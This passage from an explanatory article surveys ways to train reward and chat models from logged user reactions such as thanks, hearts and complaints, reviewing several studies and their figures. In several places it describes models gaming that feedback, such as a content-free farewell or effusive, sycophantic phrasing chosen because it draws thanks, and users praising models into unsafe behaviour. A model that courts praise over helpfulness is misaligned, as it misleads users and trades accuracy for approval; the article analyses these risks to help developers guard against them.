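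Li and colleagues combine this weighting with the corrected loss. In one of six tests on film ratings with simulated errors, the method used an additional model to fill in missing ratings. When it ignored false ratings, it misjudged a recommender's error by 10.6 percent. Correcting for them with estimated error rates reduced this to 5.6 percent, and using the true rates reduced it to 0.9 percent. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing the true error rates, even when *g* and *b* are 70 points apart.

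Wang, Pan and colleagues applied the combination to feedback on language models, such as clicks, copies and upvotes, in *CausalRM* (2026). They point out that users tend to respond to answers they feel strongly about, so the answers with feedback are not typical. They report gains of 49.2 and 32.7 percent on two safety tests. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes an unrelated method, also called CausalRM, that tries to separate what should affect a reward from what shouldn't, and reduces the influence of length and sycophantic phrasing.

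Propensity weighting works better for thumbs ratings than for thanks. A thumbs-up and a thumbs-down both show that the user chose to rate the answer, so the developer can estimate which users rate which answers and still have good and bad ratings to learn from. If the only signal is thanks, every observed rating is positive, and reweighting those ratings gives the reward model no examples of bad answers.

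Filtering out suspicious labels has a different weakness: it could remove the rare evidence the developer wants. SelectiveRM, described in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), matches only a set share of the labels with the reward model's predictions and leaves out those that fit worst with similar examples. If 1 percent of answers draw thanks, most thanked answers will resemble dozens of unthanked ones, so the thank-you will be the label that doesn't fit. The filter might also keep reflexive thanks at closing turns, where they are common enough to look consistent.

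All of these methods rely on the log, which doesn't record everything that affects a reaction. A user's good mood can raise both the chance of a response and the chance that it is positive. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, identify this kind of confounding by user-specific factors as a persistent problem in reward modelling, and favour targeted interventions over observation alone. A developer could, for example, pick a small random sample of answers and later ask the users whether they worked. Some users would ignore the question, but politeness at the end of the conversation would no longer determine which answers drew a response.

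### Limiting how the reward is used

A developer can also limit the damage from remaining errors by restricting when the reward counts. When Meta gave hearts more weight, users tapped more hearts, but the answers scored lower with its helpfulness model. Han and colleagues describe using the heart classifier to choose among answers to one set of prompts and the helpfulness model to judge answers to another. Under that arrangement, a useless farewell could still be chosen on the prompts used for hearts.

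A safer rule is to score every answer for helpfulness and let thanks or hearts decide only between answers that are about equally helpful. Suppose a user asks for the March total, and the chat model produces four candidates with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Predicted rate of thanks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct formula | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| Correct formula with a short explanation | 1.9 | 2.5% |
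| Formula that omits 31 March | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| "You're welcome! Have a great day!" | −1.0 | 5.0% |

If the developer ranked the candidates by thanks alone, the farewell would come first. If the developer first removes every candidate that scores more than 0.2 points below the most helpful one, only the two correct formulas remain, and the one with an explanation ranks higher on thanks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer an answer to one that scores 0.2 points lower about 55 percent of the time, so the rule sacrifices little helpfulness.

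The developer should measure the margin from the best candidate for the same prompt. With a fixed minimum, such as a helpfulness score of 1.5, user feedback might rarely count in long conversations, which tended to score lower at Meta.

This rule depends on the helpfulness model being accurate. If that model misses the omitted day and gives the third formula 1.9, the rule won't catch the error. Thousands of training steps could also push the chat model towards whatever earns thanks within the margin, such as a more effusive tone. A cap would reduce that pressure by giving no extra reward once the predicted rate of thanks reaches the usual level for good answers in the same situation. The developer would still need to compare each new version's helpfulness with the original model's, because small losses allowed at each update can add up.

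## Learning from what users say, not how warmly they say it

All of the corrections so far turn a user's reaction into a score and then try to repair it. A developer can instead use what the user says about an answer to produce a better one and train on that. Suppose the user with the March formula replies, "this leaves out the 31st". A language model can read the complaint and rewrite the formula. The developer can then train the chat model to give the new formula, or to prefer it to the old one.

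A bare "ok thank you!" gives the rewriting model no instruction to follow, so the developer gets no training example. Insults also lose their influence, because "this leaves out the 31st, you idiot" should lead to the same formula as a polite version of the complaint.

Counting praise and blame discards what users say. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses a prompt that has a language model reduce each message to a single word such as "positive" or "negative". The prompt gives "okay" and moving on to the next stage as typical positive signs. Under that prompt, "this leaves out the 31st" and "you idiot" would probably both count as negative, although only the first shows the developer what to fix.

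### Whether complaints lead to better answers

Liu and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 conversations with complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat. They had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than the models in those logs, write two new answers to each request. They gave it only the request for one answer, and added the original answer and the user's complaint for the other. A reward model then scored both.

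When the reward model's input included the user's complaint, the model preferred the answer based on that complaint in 48 percent of the LMSYS-Chat-1M cases and 44 percent of the WildChat cases. When the input contained only the original request, those figures fell to 19 and 9 percent. So using the complaint gave the new answer no advantage, even when the reward model had the complaint as input.

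The comparison may understate the value of complaints, because the model that saw the complaint also saw a weak answer and may have copied its faults, while the other model wrote its answer from scratch. On WildChat, when the reward model could not see the complaint, the answers written from scratch beat the originals 90 percent of the time, while those based on complaints did so only 46 percent of the time.

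Liu and colleagues also trained two small chat models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench. For comparison, they trained the same models on praise and blame alone, making praised answers more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat, with higher scores being better.

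| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and blame only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

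Using the complaint raised Vicuna's and Mistral's scores on MT-Bench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS-Chat-1M, both models' WildBench scores also fell, while on MT-Bench Vicuna improved slightly and Mistral stayed the same. The low scores for training on praise and blame are harder to interpret because that training used the original chatbots' answers, while the other kinds used answers from GPT-4o-mini.

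One explanation from Liu and colleagues is that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. In training, the model sees the original request without the complaint, so it learns to supply things that one user asked for only later. If a user asks for a formula and then complains that it has no explanation, the model learns to add explanations for people who didn't ask for them. Such additions may help when a request is vague but can make the response worse when the request is precise.

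### Corrections that a judge overlooks

The scores in these experiments came from a reward model and an LLM judge. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges miss much of what complaints contribute. They had two models revise answers from real conversations, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Both revisions started from the same answer, so this comparison isolates the complaint's effect better than Liu and colleagues' did.

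A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one, Qwen3-8B.

But when the same judge compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint, it usually chose the one written without the complaint. When only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34 percent of 215 cases for the larger model and 54 percent of 274 cases for the smaller one.

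This is probably because a judge has to detect a fault before it can credit the correction. If it misses that one formula leaves out 31 March, it will choose between two apparently correct formulas on presentation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions of answers with planted errors. Gemini chose the corrected answer 88 percent of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72 percent of the time when it had needed feedback. They also found that revisions made with feedback changed content more often, and style less often, than those made without it.

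The figures from real conversations are less certain than they look, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check on whether a revision had solved the problem (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 usable cases). Some of the corrections that the judge overlooked may not have been corrections. For the larger model, the judge chose the revision that used the complaint 32.5 percent of the time overall, and 34 percent of the time when only that revision had worked according to the check. Such a small difference could mean that the judge missed real corrections or that the check identified the wrong cases.

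The planted errors provide firmer evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model introduce faults, such as reversing a cause and its effect or leaving out an essential step. The human check agreed much better here, with a kappa of 0.81. Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of errors corrected from 86 to 96 percent for the larger model and from 49 to 81 percent for the smaller one. When the larger model corrected the error only with feedback, the judge still preferred the faulty revision in 39 percent of cases.

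These experiments provide no evidence about thanks, because the researchers removed positive feedback beforehand. They also removed complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as relevant to other people with the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86 percent of the classifications in a sample. A developer who trains a general model on every complaint would therefore include many personal preferences. The researchers also didn't train any model on the revisions, so the results don't show that the models Liu and colleagues trained were better than their WildBench scores suggest.

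When the feedback on a planted error was only a remark that a venting user might make, such as "Wrong." or "Nope.", the smaller model corrected about 60 percent of the errors, up from 49 percent. The larger model gained only about three points overall, and it corrected fewer of the errors that reversed cause and effect than it had without feedback. Every answer in this test was wrong, but real users also get angry at correct answers, so a model that always looks for a fault when someone complains may spoil a good one.

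### Training on rewritten answers

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, built a full training method on rewritten answers. They first had GPT-4o sort users' messages in WildChat:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---:|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
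| Positive feedback | 1.25% |

Only attempts with feedback lead to a rewritten answer. The researchers' example of positive feedback is a plain "Thank you", so thanks have no direct effect on this form of training.

For each attempt with feedback, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrites its earlier answer to suit the user's new message. The researchers then use direct preference optimisation to train the same model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. They also give it a short summary of how that user likes to be answered, drawn from the user's other conversations. This lets the model learn that one person wants statistics without adding them to everyone's answers.

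The rewriting prompt tells the model to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise, which gives some protection against angry replies to proper refusals. There is less protection against unfair complaints. The sorting prompt shows GPT-4o the user's two messages but not the answer between them, so it can't check whether a complaint is justified. An insult with no content fits none of the categories well, and if GPT-4o counts it as feedback, the rewriting model has to guess what was wrong.

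The feedback category is also very broad. It covers 36 percent of the messages after the first, about twice the share that *WildReward* classed as negative in the same collection. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the cultural meaning of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asks how its different social classes interpret it. The second question could easily come from a satisfied user. Treating it as a complaint teaches the model to answer it in the first reply, before the user asks.

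A reward model discards any rewritten answer that it scores below the original. With this and other quality filters, the method gained 23.4 points on later requests from WildChat users and 17.7 on standard tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without them. But if reward models share the blind spot that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in an LLM judge, this one will discard some real corrections. Where a developer can test an answer directly, for example by running a formula on dates at the end of the month, the test is a better filter.

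To see how much the complaints contributed, Jin and colleagues trained another version on new answers written without using the complaint or the original answer. OpenAI's o3 model compared each version with the ChatGPT answers in the log. The untrained model won 32.5 percent of comparisons, the version trained without complaints 46.3 percent, and the version trained with them 52.0 percent. About 14 of the 20 points gained therefore came without using the complaints. On AlpacaEval, a general test of how well models follow instructions, the three versions scored 20.9, 34.7 and 35.2 percent, so complaints added only half a point.

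This makes the disagreement with Liu and colleagues smaller than it appears. Training on complaints helped most when the test used requests from the same kind of users and took their preferences into account. It hardly helped on general questions. Ten human judges preferred the model trained with complaints to the untrained model in 72.6 percent of comparisons, but they didn't compare it with the model trained without complaints.

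Jin and colleagues' second method needs no reaction from the user. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model picks the best and worst using the summary of the user's preferences. The method can therefore learn from people who never comment, and its score of 51.3 percent nearly matched the other method's. But the summary is based on everything the user has typed, so the user's manners could still influence training. For example, a language model might infer that someone who always says thank you wants a warm, chatty assistant.

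### Rereading the answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewriting. They calculate how likely the chat model was to produce each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, then calculate it again with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for each token is:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, o,\, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})}$$

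*x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the user's next message, *yᵢ* is the token, *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer before that token, and *π* is the probability the model assigns. Training makes a token more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05. The signals are then +0.25 and −2.5, so training mainly discourages the model from continuing after "YES". The complaint affects the part of the answer it concerns, without the developer needing a labelling model or a reward model.

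The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a set of conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. In a separate run, they trained it on the same number of exchanges from a random sample of WildChat.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Exact instructions | Maths and coding | Creative writing | Knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
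| WildFeedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| Random WildChat | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and larger when the messages contain more feedback. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on maths and coding. The method works only if the model can tell from a message what it should have done differently, and the researchers suggest that smaller models do this less reliably.

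Unrelated messages have little effect. When a user follows a request for an email with "What is 27\*4?", the signal is close to zero throughout the answer. Conversations that end without a reply from the user have no effect, because there is no next message to use. This excluded about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations.

However, thanks may still affect training. Kleine Buening and colleagues list positive reactions among the messages that can produce a strong signal. If "ok thank you!" makes the model more confident in its previous answer, training will reinforce the March formula, including its mistake. The researchers don't report results for thanks alone, but a developer could measure the effect by adding the same thank-you after answers that experts have marked right or wrong. If the signal is equally positive for both, the method is rewarding politeness.

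The researchers also don't report how the method responds to insults. An insult without content might make the whole answer less likely or have no effect. They warn that the method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. This applies to praise too, since some users praise a model for breaking its rules. The researchers suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's next message, so that the model has some basis for resisting such attempts.

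The method can also reduce pleasantries when users object to them. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user who disliked opening praise such as "Good question." and closing remarks such as "I hope this helps!" Qwen3-8B learned from that user's replies to leave these out, and largely kept doing so while it learned other preferences. But users who dislike such remarks rarely say so in real logs, so a developer can't count on complaints to remove them.

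### What a developer loses by ignoring praise

Training on complaints replaces one selection bias with another. Jin and colleagues found that, of 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0 percent wanted concise answers and 49.9 percent wanted fuller ones. Suppose 15 percent of the first group complain about length, but only 5 percent of the second. Among 10,000 users, about 540 would ask for shorter answers and 250 for longer ones. More than two-thirds of the complaints would be requests for shorter answers, even though more users want longer ones.

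Jin and colleagues made this selection stricter by keeping only users who gave meaningful feedback. Someone who only says thank you, or says nothing, has no influence on the rewritten answers. Conversations that go badly also supply more of the data, because attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of users' messages after the fifth turn. Limiting each user's share of the examples reduces the influence of people who complain constantly, but people who never complain are still left out.

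Complaints also show what to change but not what to keep. Suppose the new March formula includes the last day but drops an explanation that most users found helpful. A developer who trains the model to prefer the new answer rewards both changes. A message like "the explanation really helped" would be evidence against dropping the explanation, but a method that uses only complaints ignores it.

Good evidence supports using complaints in training. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) compared versions of an agent that learned from the people giving it instructions. The version that learned only from positive feedback improved more slowly than versions that also used negative feedback, and it drew more complaints. The comparison doesn't show that developers can safely ignore praise, however.

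Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, use both. In their system, a judge model votes on whether each message is positive, negative or neutral, and another part extracts a hint when the message contains a useful correction. A message such as "thanks, looks good" counts as approval but produces no hint. They report that combining the two works better in their experiments, which used simulated users for the personal assistant. But this rewards reflexive thank-yous again, so the developer still needs the signal rates for good and bad answers.

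A more cautious compromise is to use praise with evaluative content, such as "that fixed the build error", only for testing. The developer can save each answer praised this way with its request, then check after each round of training whether the new model still solves the same problems. This can show the developer when training on complaints has damaged something that worked, without rewarding the model for being thanked.
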